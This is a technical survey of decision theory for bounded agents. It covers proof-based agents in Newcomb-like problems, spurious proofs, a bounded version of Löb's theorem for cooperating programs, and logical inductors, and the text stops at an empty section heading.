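Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, place the theory of boundedly rational inductive agents in a line of work on learning through markets that goes back to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of rules that bid for the right to post messages. Their "deep market" is an auction that does take later rounds into account. The highest bidder buys the right to act and collect the reward, pays its bid to the previous owner of that right, and later receives the next winner's bid. A bidder therefore profits from leaving things in a good state, because the next bidder will pay more to take over. In the example with $f$, a hypothesis that one-boxes would lose 5 now but hand over a slightly fuller box for all later rounds, and in principle the next buyer should pay for that. At equilibrium, each bidder has an incentive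 to bid the full value of the present state, including future rewards. Earlier work they cite proves that a Nash equilibrium of such a market produces the best overall policy if the winner pays the second-highest bid. But this doesn't show that an arbitrary list of hypotheses will ever reach equilibrium, whereas Theorem 1 holds for any list that meets its conditions on computation.

*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a forum comment that came out of joint thinking with Sam Eisenstat, explains why auctions have difficulty with plans that take several steps. It considers an auction in which the owner of a plan must sell to anyone who offers more than the owner paid. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss the next day, and the day after that gives a reward of 15 if the coin landed heads and 5 if it landed tails. The reward is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder pays 10 for it.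 If the coin lands heads, another bidder, the "hyena", buys the plan for slightly over 10 and collects the 15. If it lands tails, the hyena offers nothing and the first bidder keeps the 5. The first bidder therefore gets only about 7.5 on average and will no longer bid 10, so the agent might prefer another action worth only 8.

If owners don't have to sell, a rich early bidder can buy up long stretches of the future cheaply and keep better plans out. Competition would weaken the hyena, because two bidders that both see the coin land heads should bid the price up to nearly 15, which gives the original owner the full value of its plan. The sensible bidder could also make its own bids depend on the coin, but then every bidder has to track details it could ignore if it simply estimated average value.

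### Many outcomes meet the criterion

The criterion permits very different behaviour when the rewards depend on another learner. Theorem 5 applies to two boundedly rational inductive agents that repeatedly play the same game against each other. A player's security level here is the most it can guarantee with a single fixed action, whatever the other player does. For any pattern of joint play that earns each player strictly more than its security level, there are agents that meet the criterion and whose long-run play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern, whatever hypotheses they cover. Conversely, if both agents cover at least the simplest hypotheses, each of which always recommends one action, each agent earns at least its security level in the long run.

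In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player may cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Mutual cooperation pays more than the security level of 1/3, so the agents may learn to cooperate nearly all the time. Oesterheld and colleagues see this as a strength, since many other learning rules necessarily end in mutual defection. They also stress that these agents consider only the present round, whereas the usual explanation of cooperation in repeated games is that players cooperate now to be treated well later.

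The proof shows how weak the tests can be. Both agents always estimate 1/2, and they cooperate in most rounds. In a small share of rounds, one agent tests every hypothesis that recommends a particular action and promises more than 1/2, while the other agent plays whatever gives that action the lowest payoff. A hypothesis that recommends defecting is therefore tested only in rounds where the other player also defects. It earns 1/3 each time and falls further short of its promise, so the agent has formal grounds to reject it, even though it would have earned 1 in an ordinary round against a cooperating partner.

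Here the rigged tests keep both players cooperating, but a stronger party that can predict when the agent is testing could rig the tests for its own benefit. It could make every hypothesis that promises a high payoff fail whenever the agent tests it, and the agent would still meet the criterion while earning little more than its security level.

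## Searching for proofs under a time limit

Learning by trial takes many rounds, and a stronger party can rig the trials. An agent that has a full description of its situation can instead try to prove, before it acts, what each act would pay. This method is one form of the "mathematical intuition subroutine" that Dai assumed but did not describe, and it works even if the agent meets the predictor only once. However, an agent that searches too long can prove something that makes it lose the million.

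### An agent that proves what each act pays

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a world made of two deterministic programs. The world program $U$ computes a payoff, and the agent program $A$ returns an act. $U$ runs $A$ as part of its calculation, and the agent has the source code of both. In Newcomb's problem, $A$ returns 1 to one-box and 2 to two-box. $U$ puts a million dollars in box B if $A = 1$, then pays out the contents of box B, plus 1,000 dollars if $A = 2$.

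The proof-based agent works like this:

1. It goes through all proofs up to a fixed length in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers.
2. It collects every theorem of the form "if $A = a$, then $U = u$".
3. It finds the theorem with the highest $u$ and returns the $a$ in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, one short proof of this kind shows that one-boxing implies a payoff of 1,000,000, and another shows that two-boxing implies 1,000. Both follow from the code of $U$ alone, so the agent doesn't have to analyse itself. It returns 1, meaning it one-boxes, and receives 1,000,000.

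A deterministic agent returns only one act, so one of the two theorems has a false premise. In logic, "if $X$, then $Y$" is true whenever $X$ is false, whatever $Y$ is. But the agent makes the premise of its chosen theorem true by acting on it, so if the formal system proves only true statements, the agent receives the payoff it proved. For the same reason, it will never find a proof that two-boxing pays a billion dollars. If it did, it would two-box and receive less, which would make the theorem false.

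Slepnev called the method completely impractical because going through all proofs takes far too long. He wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still compare acts it won't take. However, the comparison is flawed because nothing guarantees that the theorems about those acts are informative.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. In a version that Demski and Garrabrant analyse, the agent searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if $A = 5$, then $U = x$, and if $A = 10$, then $U = y$", where $A$ is the bill it takes, $U$ is its payoff, and $x$ is greater than $y$. It takes the five if it finds such a proof and the ten otherwise. If the search is long enough, it finds one and the agent takes the five, even though the payoff is the value of the bill.

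Let $P$ be the statement "if $A = 5$, then $U = 5$, and if $A = 10$, then $U = 0$". Suppose the agent finds a proof of $P$. Then it takes the five and gets 5 dollars, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because its premise, $A = 10$, is false. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves $P$. The agent eventually finds that proof and takes the five.

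Such a proof is called spurious. It contains no logical mistake, but it puts the payoff of the ten-dollar bill at zero only because the agent won't take it. More thinking doesn't help, and the agent can't learn the real payoff from experience because it never takes the bill.

Looking for short proofs first helps in this simple case. The obvious proofs, that each bill pays its face value, are very short, so an agent that stops once it has a payoff for each act will take the ten. This can fail if the payoff is harder to compute. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012), the world program does a long calculation before it pays out the ten dollars. The intended proof has to follow that calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it, so the spurious proof may be shorter.

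Slepnev also describes an agent that gets its proofs from another program, checks each one, and acts only on valid proofs. A malicious supplier can still make the agent take the five by finding a valid proof that five is the best available payoff and handing it over. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. So an agent that can check proofs but can't find its own can't safely rely on a stronger party's proofs, even if they are all valid.

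Some doubt about the situation doesn't remove the problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95 percent. Doubt about its own hardware may also mislead it. If the agent thinks it would turn right only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it may avoid turning right because damaged circuits have bad consequences. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* notes that agents that use probabilities instead of proofs have a similar problem.

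Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to the comparison between acts. An agent that accepts any act it can prove pays at least $7 will take the $10, because it needs only a theorem about the act it actually takes. In Newcomb's problem, an agent with a target of $1 million would one-box in the same way. But someone has to choose the target. An agent that instead sticks to a default act unless it can prove another is better has the same problem as before. If its default is to take the $10, it may prove that taking the $5 pays $5 and taking the $10 pays $1, and switch.

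### Two ways to block spurious proofs

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) keeps the comparison but adds a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether the formal system proves that it won't take some act $a$. If so, it takes $a$ at once.

The rule blocks spurious proofs in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the system proved that one-boxing pays $42. It also proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and together these imply that the agent doesn't one-box. The rule would then make the agent one-box, so the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore proves just one payoff for each action.

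To apply the rule, the agent must know whether a proof of any length exists, which no ordinary program can always determine. Slepnev gives the agent a halting oracle to determine this. The oracle also removes the need for a fixed limit on proof length, which he regarded as an arbitrary constant that the agent can't derive from the world program.

*A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev, 2012) replaces the oracle with a second, much longer search. The agent first searches for proofs until it has proved a payoff for every act. Let $L$ be the length of the longest proof it used. It then searches all proofs shorter than $10^L$ for a proof that it won't take some act. If it finds one, it takes that act. Otherwise, it takes the act with the highest payoff from the first search.

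Suppose the first search produced a spurious proof that the better of two acts pays nothing. A proof has to state what it proves, so $L$ is probably larger than the length of the world program. In a simple problem, $10^L$ then leaves plenty of room for the intended proof that the act pays 10. Together, the two proofs imply that the agent won't take the act. The second search finds this theorem, and the agent responds by taking the act, which contradicts the theorem. A sound system can't produce such a contradiction, so the first search never finds the spurious proof. The argument fails if the intended proof is exponentially longer than the spurious one, which could happen when the payoff depends on a very long calculation.

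### Agent Simulates Predictor

The world program in Newcomb's problem above predicts the agent perfectly by running it. In Agent Simulates Predictor, which Slepnev published in 2011 and credited to Gary Drescher, the agent has more computing time than the predictor and can run it to the end. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much it can compute, instead of running the agent.

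The agent's extra time costs it the million:

1. The agent runs the predictor and learns the forecast.
2. If the forecast is one-boxing, the agent can prove that two-boxing pays 1,001,000 dollars. If the forecast is two-boxing, it can prove that two-boxing pays 1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. It two-boxes either way.
3. The predictor can work out step 2 without running the agent. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves box B empty.

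The agent's simulation correctly shows that the box is empty. An updateless agent is supposed to consider how the forecast varies with its own choice, but an agent that has already calculated the forecast finds no variation, because "the forecast is two-boxing" is a theorem whichever act the agent supposes it will take. Drescher observed that the agent would be better off with a different decision theory that the predictor could tell would not two-box.

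In the formal version, the predictor also has stronger axioms. In the discussion of *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev explains that the predictor can take the consistency of the agent's formal system as an axiom, whereas the agent can't prove it. The predictor needs some such assumption to be sure that the agent won't act on a false theorem. The agent also can't prove that the predictor's system is sound. If it could, it would know that it can't two-box when the predictor has forecast one-boxing. Because it doesn't know this, it has to treat $1,001,000 as a possible payoff.

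Three set-ups show how time and axioms affect the result. Two of them use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The predictor fills box B only if it proves that the agent will one-box.

| Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | Peano arithmetic, no limit | Agent one-boxes and gets 1,000,000 |
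| Peano arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | Agent two-boxes and gets 1,000 |
| Peano arithmetic, short search | Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that it is consistent, longer search | Agent one-boxes and gets 1,000,000 |

The agent that uses ZFC can prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor will find a proof of this, because any finite calculation can be checked step by step in Peano arithmetic. It can also prove that if it two-boxes, the predictor won't find a proof of one-boxing, because Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent can prove both without replaying its own run, since a proof that it stops within $N$ steps can be about as short as $\log N$. It then has a proof that one-boxing pays a million and no proof that anything pays more.

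The agent with unlimited time and weaker axioms behaves as in Drescher's story. It differs from the ZFC agent in both time and axioms, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference explains its behavior. The third agent also has weaker axioms than its predictor and can't prove that the predictor is reliable. But it searches only long enough to prove that the predictor would discover a decision to one-box, and stops long before it could work out the forecast. It finds no proof of a payoff above a million, so it one-boxes. An agent can therefore do well without proving that the predictor is sound, as long as it doesn't search for too long.

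The two-boxing agent proved that one-boxing pays nothing, even though a program that simply one-boxed would have received a million. This counts against the defense that the agent had no proof of the predictor's consistency and acted correctly on what it knew.

Limiting every search to a short time would solve this problem but worsen the agent's performance on others where long calculations help. The agent might prove that acting on any proof above a certain length leaves it with only 1,000 dollars, but its decision rule can't use that theorem because it always acts on the highest payoff it has proved. Another approach is to choose a policy before the long calculation begins, since calculating the forecast does no harm if the agent then ignores it.

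### The limited predictor problem

In March 2012 Slepnev published a related problem, with much of the credit going to Wei Dai. The predictor runs the agent for $N$ steps. If the agent finishes in that time, the predictor knows its choice; otherwise, it assumes the agent will two-box. A program that immediately returns "one box" gets the million, but Slepnev wanted a general agent that would reach this answer by the same method it uses for other problems.

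An agent with a halting oracle can find the proof it needs to one-box. The oracle answers each question in a single step, so the agent's running time is short and has a provable upper limit. If that limit is below $N$, the formal system proves that the predictor's simulation will finish and match the agent's choice. It follows that one-boxing pays a million, so the agent one-boxes. This assumes that the predictor can also simulate the oracle's answers.

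Without an oracle, the agent fails if $N$ is algorithmically random, as most large numbers are, meaning that no program much shorter than $N$ can print it. Suppose $N$ has 100 random binary digits. The predictor's code has to contain $N$, so it is more than about 100 bits long. Any proof about the payoff has to quote the world program, which includes the predictor, so the proof is at least that long too. There are $2^{100}$ strings of 100 bits, which is more than $N$, so an agent that searches all possible proofs in order of length will use more than $N$ steps before it reaches the one it needs. By then the predictor has given up and left the box empty. A larger random $N$ doesn't help, because each extra binary digit roughly doubles both the time allowed and the number of strings to search.

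The argument applies to exhaustive search and might not hold for an agent with a better way of finding proofs. What the agent does when its search fails also matters. Suppose $N$ is about $10^{30}$ and the agent has to stop after $10^{15}$ steps. The agent won't find the proof, but the predictor will easily follow the agent's search to the end. The agent gets the million if it is programmed to one-box when it runs out of time, and 1,000 if it is programmed to two-box.

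Slepnev's solution for ordinary programs works when $N$ is very large but has a short definition. The agent looks for theorems of the form

$$\text{if } A = a \text{ and } A \text{ stops in fewer than } g(L) \text{ steps, then } U = u.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the proof, and $g(L)$ is an upper limit on the agent's running time if it stops searching at that length. After finding a theorem for each act, the agent runs the same kind of guard search as before, up to length $10^L$, to keep out spurious proofs.

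The condition on running time makes a short proof possible. If $N$ is larger than $g(L)$, an agent that stops in fewer than $g(L)$ steps also stops before the predictor's deadline, so the predictor sees its choice and one-boxing pays a million. The agent then one-boxes and stops in time, which makes both parts of the premise true. A reader asked whether the agent needed to mention its running time, and Slepnev replied that he saw no obvious short proof without it.

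The method works for every $N$ above $g(L)$, where $L$ is the length of the intended proof. This is an enormous number. If the intended proof is 1,000 characters long, the guard search covers proofs of up to $10^{1000}$ characters and takes very roughly

$$10^{10^{1000}}$$

steps. A predictor could still exceed this with $N = 10^{10^{10^6}}$, which takes only a few characters to define. No physical predictor or agent could run for anything like that long. The result shows that a program can in principle reason its way to one-boxing by controlling its own running time, but it gives no usable method.

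In both of these problems, the agent has to finish early enough to be predicted. A predictor rewards one-boxing only if it can establish, by simulation or by proof, that the agent will one-box. An agent with time to spare can make itself unpredictable by continuing to think. In the limited predictor problem, returning the same answer sooner never lowers the payoff. A far more powerful predictor can predict the agent almost no matter how long the agent thinks, but the agent still has to prove that it can, within its own much smaller limit.

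### Löb's theorem when proofs have a limited length

The ordinary version of Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but not that an agent with limited time can find it. The theorem's proof shows what a bounded version has to add. Here $\Box P$ means "$P$ is provable", and we suppose that the system proves $\Box P \to P$.

1. By a standard construction, there is a sentence $\psi$ that the system proves equivalent to "if $\psi$ is provable, then $P$".
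2. Suppose $\psi$ is provable. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so it is also provable that $\psi$ is provable. Combining this with $\psi$ itself gives a proof of $P$.
3. The system can carry out step 2, so it proves $\Box\psi \to \Box P$. Together with $\Box P \to P$, this gives $\Box\psi \to P$.
4. But $\Box\psi \to P$ is equivalent to $\psi$, so the system has now proved $\psi$. It can therefore prove $\Box\psi$ as well, and $P$ follows.

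Each step adds length. In particular, a proof that some proof exists may be longer than the proof it describes. Let $E(n)$ be the length needed to prove that a given proof of $n$ characters exists, and let $\Box_n P$ mean "$P$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters".

Critch (2016) proved a version for statements $p(k)$ that depend on a number $k$. Suppose the system proves, for all $k$ above some threshold, that

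$$\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k).$$

Then the system proves $p(k)$ for every $k$ above a second threshold, provided that the computable function $f$ grows fast enough. It is enough for $f(k)$ to grow faster than $E(c \log k)$ for every constant $c$.

The logarithm appears because the system proves the general statement once, in a proof of fixed length. Applying it to a particular $k$ only requires writing $k$ down, which takes about $\log k$ characters. For example, let $E(n) = n^2$, $c = 1{,}000$ and $f(k) = k$, and write $k$ in binary. At $k = 10^6$, the proof may need about $4 \times 10^8$ characters, far more than the million allowed. At $k = 10^{12}$, it may need about $1.6 \times 10^9$, well under the limit of $10^{12}$.

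Pavel Pudlák had earlier studied proofs of limited length. Critch explains in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that those results didn't quite apply to the agents he wanted to study, because these agents often refer to the lengths of proofs about themselves. Critch (2019) writes in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* that the theorem applies to systems with limited resources, such as theorem provers and formal verification software.

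### Cooperation between programs with different limits

Critch applied the theorem to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player is a program that can read the other's source code. FairBot with limit $k$ searches for a proof, at most $k$ characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

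Two FairBots cooperate with each other if their limits are large enough, even though each needs a reason to expect cooperation from the other before it cooperates itself. They could not do this by simulating each other, because neither would finish. Let $q$ be the statement "both cooperate". If $q$ had a short enough proof, each would find it and cooperate, which would make $q$ true. The bounded theorem then implies that $q$ does have such a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

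The two programs' limits don't have to be equal. Critch's theorem covers programs $A_m$ and $B_n$, with limits $m$ and $n$, that may be written quite differently, as long as each cooperates whenever it has a short enough proof that the other will. There is a threshold $r$ such that both cooperate whenever $m$ and $n are both above $r$. A program with a limit just above $r$ can thus cooperate with one whose limit is a trillion times greater, since each needs only a proof that fits within the smaller limit.

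A huge difference in limits creates one difficulty. The code of $B_n$ contains the number $n$, and a proof about $B_n$ has to include that code. If $n$ has two trillion digits, a program limited to a trillion characters couldn't even write it down. Critch's programs therefore get an allowance for the length $\ell$ of the opponent's code, so that $A_m$ accepts proofs of up to

$$m + G(\ell)$$

characters. Cooperation follows if two growth conditions hold. $G(\ell)$ must grow faster than $E(c\,\ell)$ for every constant $c$, so that the program with the lower limit can still handle a long opponent. And $k$ must grow faster than $E(c\log k)$, so that the program with the higher limit has enough room without relying on the allowance. If $E$ is a polynomial, $k$ meets its condition automatically, and the designer can choose a $G$ that meets the other.

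Earlier programs of this kind, which Tennenholtz studied in 2004 and Fortnow in 2009, checked whether the opponent's program was identical to their own and cooperated if it was. This test is fragile because a trivial difference in the code can end cooperation. Critch's programs need only a proof of how the opponent will behave.

The theorem still requires that each program have the other's source code, that both use the same proof system, and that the stronger program cooperate when it finds the right proof. FairBot won't cooperate with a predictor that would defect anyway, but it can't make that predictor cooperate. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though defecting would give FairBot a better outcome.

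A small change in the programs can reverse the result. Suppose each program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Both then defect if their limits are large enough, even though this rule looks more generous than FairBot's. If there were a short proof that both defect, each would find it and defect, so by the same theorem such a proof exists. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that designs one might expect to defect can cooperate, and the reverse. They list ten open problems and argue that current game theory is poorly equipped to predict the outcome of even a single game between programs that read each other's code.

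Unequal programs may also be able to cooperate by a more direct argument. In *Some constructions for proof based cooperation without Loeb*, program $A$ tries to prove "if $A$ cooperates, then $B$ cooperates", while $B$ tries to prove that $A$ cooperates. If $A$ cooperates, $B$ can verify this by checking $A$'s finite run, and $B$ then cooperates. This argument proves the statement $A$ was trying to prove, so both programs cooperate. The post's author later wondered whether the construction was closer to Löb's theorem than it had first appeared.

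In Newcomb's problem, $A$ is the agent, which cooperates by one-boxing, and $B$ is a predictor that fills the box if it proves that the agent will one-box. The agent needs to prove only that its one-boxing would lead the predictor to fill the box. When proof length is limited, this is true only if the predictor's limit allows a proof that covers the agent's whole run, including the agent's own search.

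## Estimating instead of proving: decisions from a logical inductor

An agent that decides by searching for proofs has no basis for choosing until it finds one, and a proof about a far stronger predictor may be too long to find. The agent could instead assign a probability to "the predictor expects one-boxing", revise it as it calculates more, and take the act with the highest estimated payoff. A logical inductor assigns such a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about programs that the agent has no time to run.

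### A market in mathematical sentences

A logical inductor treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7. Prices change daily, while a slow theorem prover adds to a public list of proved sentences. On day $n$, the list might hold every sentence that has a Peano arithmetic proof of at most $n$ characters.

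Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is a program that receives the day's number $n$ and writes an order in time bounded by a polynomial in $n$. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the criterion as the requirement that no such trader with a finite tolerance for risk earns unlimited profits.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. By the time the proof appears, say on day 10, it has risked about 5 dollars, and from then on it gains 50 cents on every share. Its gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, so these prices fail the criterion. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose it spends 5 dollars on ten shares in $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten in $\psi$ at 30 cents. Once the prover shows that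 at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars, even if nobody ever finds out which.

*Logical Induction* gives a program that finds suitable prices. Each day it adds up the orders of a growing list of traders, giving less weight to those further down the list and capping each one's losses with a budget. It then looks for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the rules require every trader's order to change gradually as prices change. No trader can make unlimited profits, because the combination would then make them too.

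A logical inductor needs more computation than the trading programs it combines. If it could calculate its prices in polynomial time, a trader could repeat the calculation and win every bet on sentences about those prices. The same kind of diagonal argument shows that the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues needs more computation than the programs it combines.

The criterion constrains the prices of claims about computations that are too long to run. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and run far longer on each new input. The theorem prover can confirm the claim for input $n$ only by running the program, which might take until day $2^n$. But once $n$ is large enough, the claim's price is already close to 1 dollar on day $n$. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these claims cheaply and wait for the proofs. The prices of the three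 possible outputs must also approach a total of about 1 dollar, even while nobody can tell which output is right. And if no efficient method predicts remote decimal digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents until the digit is known.

These guarantees hold only in the long run. A logical inductor remains one even if every price on day 23 is changed to zero. *Logical Induction* also proves that no computable function gives, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays close to 1 dollar. An agent that must decide today therefore can't tell whether its prices have settled.

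### Trusting a stronger system by its results

The Löbian obstacle makes it hard for an agent to prove that a predictor with stronger axioms is trustworthy. A logical inductor can come to trust the predictor's results without such a proof. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start believing the others. If a fast program produces an endless series of claims that are all theorems of the inductor's own system, the inductor's prices for new claims approach 1 dollar long before anyone has checked them.

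This covers much of what the agent could learn from a stronger system. Suppose the inductor's theorem prover uses only Peano arithmetic, and a fast program lists claims that ZFC has proved about what particular programs output. If ZFC is consistent, these claims are all true, because if a finite run contradicted one, ZFC could also prove the opposite. Peano arithmetic can also prove each claim by following the run step by step, though the proof may be enormously long. The inductor therefore comes to accept the claims as they arrive, because the earlier ones it could check were true.

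The prices also come to reflect a limited trust in the stronger system itself. Choose any computable function $f$, however fast it grows. If ZFC is consistent, then

$$\mathbb{P}_n\big(\text{ZFC yields no contradiction within } f(n) \text{ symbols}\big) \to 1,$$

where $\mathbb{P}_n$ is the price on day $n$. Someone who simply assumed that every theory was consistent until refuted would do equally well on this test. But the inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories early. If a fast program lists theories that all contain contradictions, the price of "this theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 dollar on each, even when the shortest contradiction is very far away. The unrestricted claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent keeps a price strictly between 0 and 1 forever, since neither it nor its negation ever appears on the list of theorems.

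An inductor similarly trusts its own later prices. Roughly, the present price of a sentence, conditional on its later price being above $p$, is at least $p$. This is close to what Dorst and colleagues call Total Trust, with the expert replaced by the same inductor after more calculation. The condition needs a blurred threshold because some sentences refer to their own later price. For example, the sentence "tomorrow's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is certainly false if its price tomorrow is exactly 50 cents.

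### Why the agent has to explore

To choose with these prices, the agent needs an estimate of its payoff for each act. Let $A_n$ be its act on day $n$, and let $U_n$ be its payoff, a number between 0 and 1 that some calculation fixes. The inductor estimates $U_n$ by averaging prices:

$$\mathbb{E}_n(U_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{P}_n\big(U_n > i/n\big).$$

An estimate conditional on an act uses conditional prices in place of ordinary ones. A sentence's conditional price is the price of the sentence and the act both being true, divided by the price of the act. The simplest evidential rule is to take the act with the highest conditional estimate.

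In 2017 Garrabrant showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that this rule can fail even on the five-and-ten problem. Let the payoff be $U_n = A_n/10$, so that the five-dollar bill is worth 0.5 and the ten-dollar bill is worth 1. The agent is

$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10),\\ 10 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

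There is a logical inductor for which this agent ends up taking the five every time. In this inductor, one trader has most of the money and deals in conditional contracts. A contract on the ten pays $U_n$ if the agent takes the ten and refunds the buyer if it doesn't. The rich trader sells these contracts until their price is near 0, and it holds the price of contracts on the five at 0.5. The agent compares the two prices and takes the five. The contracts on the five were priced correctly and those on the ten are void, so the rich trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day.

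Other traders may correctly estimate that the ten is worth 1, but they don't have enough wealth to move the price, and they can't make money from their estimate because their contracts on the ten never pay. This is Garrabrant's first obstacle. Nobody observes the results of an act the agent doesn't take, so no loss ever corrects a false estimate of them. A reader proposed giving new money to traders who would bet on every act before each decision, so that each act at least looked possible. Sam Eisenstat replied that this would not hurt the rich trader, which loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the ten.

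Exploration makes the agent take the ten occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any act whose price has fallen below a small number $\varepsilon$, and otherwise follows the estimates. Contracts on the ten then sometimes pay out, the rich trader loses money each time, and the agent eventually takes the ten in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds. The rule resembles "playing chicken with the universe", but is triggered by a low price instead of a proof that the agent won't take the act. A sound proof-based agent never has to act on its rule, but this agent does so regularly. If one of the acts is disastrous, the agent will eventually take it, even if $\varepsilon$ is small.

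The agent can also decide when to explore by using a sentence about its own price:

$$S_n \leftrightarrow \mathbb{P}_n(S_n) < \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sentence is true if its price is below 1 cent. Traders would buy if the price were clearly lower than that, because the share would be sure to pay a dollar, and they would sell if it were clearly higher. The price therefore settles so close to 1 cent that traders can't tell which side it is on, and about one such sentence in a hundred turns out true. On days when the sentence is true, the agent explores by taking the act it least expects to take. The exploration looks random to anyone with no more computing power than the traders, but a much stronger predictor can calculate the price exactly and knows in advance when the agent will explore.

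### Weak predictors and strong ones

Two agents in the literature, LIEDT and LICDT, use this design. LIEDT, the evidential agent, compares the expected payoffs conditional on each act. LICDT, the causal agent, conditions on both exploring and taking the act, so it judges an act by what happened when it took that act as an experiment. This is meant to remove correlations between the agent's reasons for acting and the rest of the world.

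Suppose first that the predictor is no stronger than the agent and uses the same inductor. Let $p_n$ be the price of "the agent one-boxes" on day $n$. The predictor puts 10 in box B with probability $p_n$, and the other box holds 1. The price $p_n$ is itself the result of a calculation, and an inductor comes to have accurate estimates of its own current prices. So the conditional estimates approach

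$$\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid \text{one box}) \approx 10\,p_n, \qquad \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid \text{both}) \approx 10\,p_n + 1,$$

before scaling to the range from 0 to 1. Two-boxing looks better by 1 whatever $p_n$ is, so the evidential agent comes to two-box on every day when it isn't exploring.

The forecast depends only on $p_n$, which the agent already knows, so the agent learns nothing more about the box from learning which act it takes. The 25-year-old who knew that the predictor went by age was in the same position, and so was Hoang's agent when the predictor had no extra data. Exploration doesn't create a link between act and forecast, because the predictor can't tell when the agent will explore.

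As with the value-based learners of Bell and colleagues, the forecast then follows the agent's behaviour, and $p_n$ falls to the rate of exploration. If the agent explores on 2 percent of days, it earns about 1.2 on ordinary days, whereas it would have earned nearly 10 by always one-boxing.

If the predictor instead knows the act itself, box B holds 10 when the agent one-boxes and nothing when it two-boxes, so one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing 1. This holds on exploration days too, because a strong enough predictor foresees the exploration. Both agents therefore learn to one-box. The causal agent does so because the contents of the box vary with its act in its experiments, as though the act caused them. It learns about causes only from those experiments, so it can't distinguish someone who always knows its act in advance from someone who reacts afterwards. An ordinary causal decision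 theorist would object that the predictor filled the box before the agent acted.

In an intermediate case, the predictor sees the act in a fraction $s$ of rounds and uses $p_n$ in the rest, and the agent can't tell which kind of round it is in.

| What the predictor knows | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $p_n$ | $10p_n$ | $10p_n + 1$ | Two-boxing |
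| The act in a fraction $s$ of rounds | $10s + 10(1-s)p_n$ | $10(1-s)p_n + 1$ | One-boxing if $s > 0.1$ |
| The act in every round | 10 | 1 | One-boxing |

With the usual payoffs of a million and a thousand dollars, the threshold for $s$ is 0.001. The agent only has to notice that the contents of the box vary with its choice, which gets easier as the predictor improves. It doesn't need a model of how a stronger predictor works. Against a predictor of equal power, the agent knows everything the forecast depends on, and that knowledge leads it to two-box.

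The problem with predictors of similar power arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma as well as in Newcomb's problem. Garrabrant describes an evidential agent playing against an opponent about as powerful as itself that tries to imitate it. If both begin by cooperating, the agent's occasional exploratory defections surprise the opponent and earn high payoffs. The agent therefore learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect it.

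A predictor that knows the act can also exploit these agents. Suppose a disaster that costs the agent 2 happens with probability 0.01. A blackmailer who can foresee both the disaster and the agent's response sends a letter asking for 1 if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster has happened, or the agent will pay. When the agent has a letter and experiments with paying, there turns out to be no disaster. When it experiments with refusing, there is one. Both agents conclude that paying saves them 1, and they pay. A policy of paying costs 1.01 per round on average, because it brings a letter whenever there is no disaster. Refusing costs only 0.02. (The calculation assumes that exploration is rare compared with the disaster.)

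### Exploration that the predictor can or can't foresee

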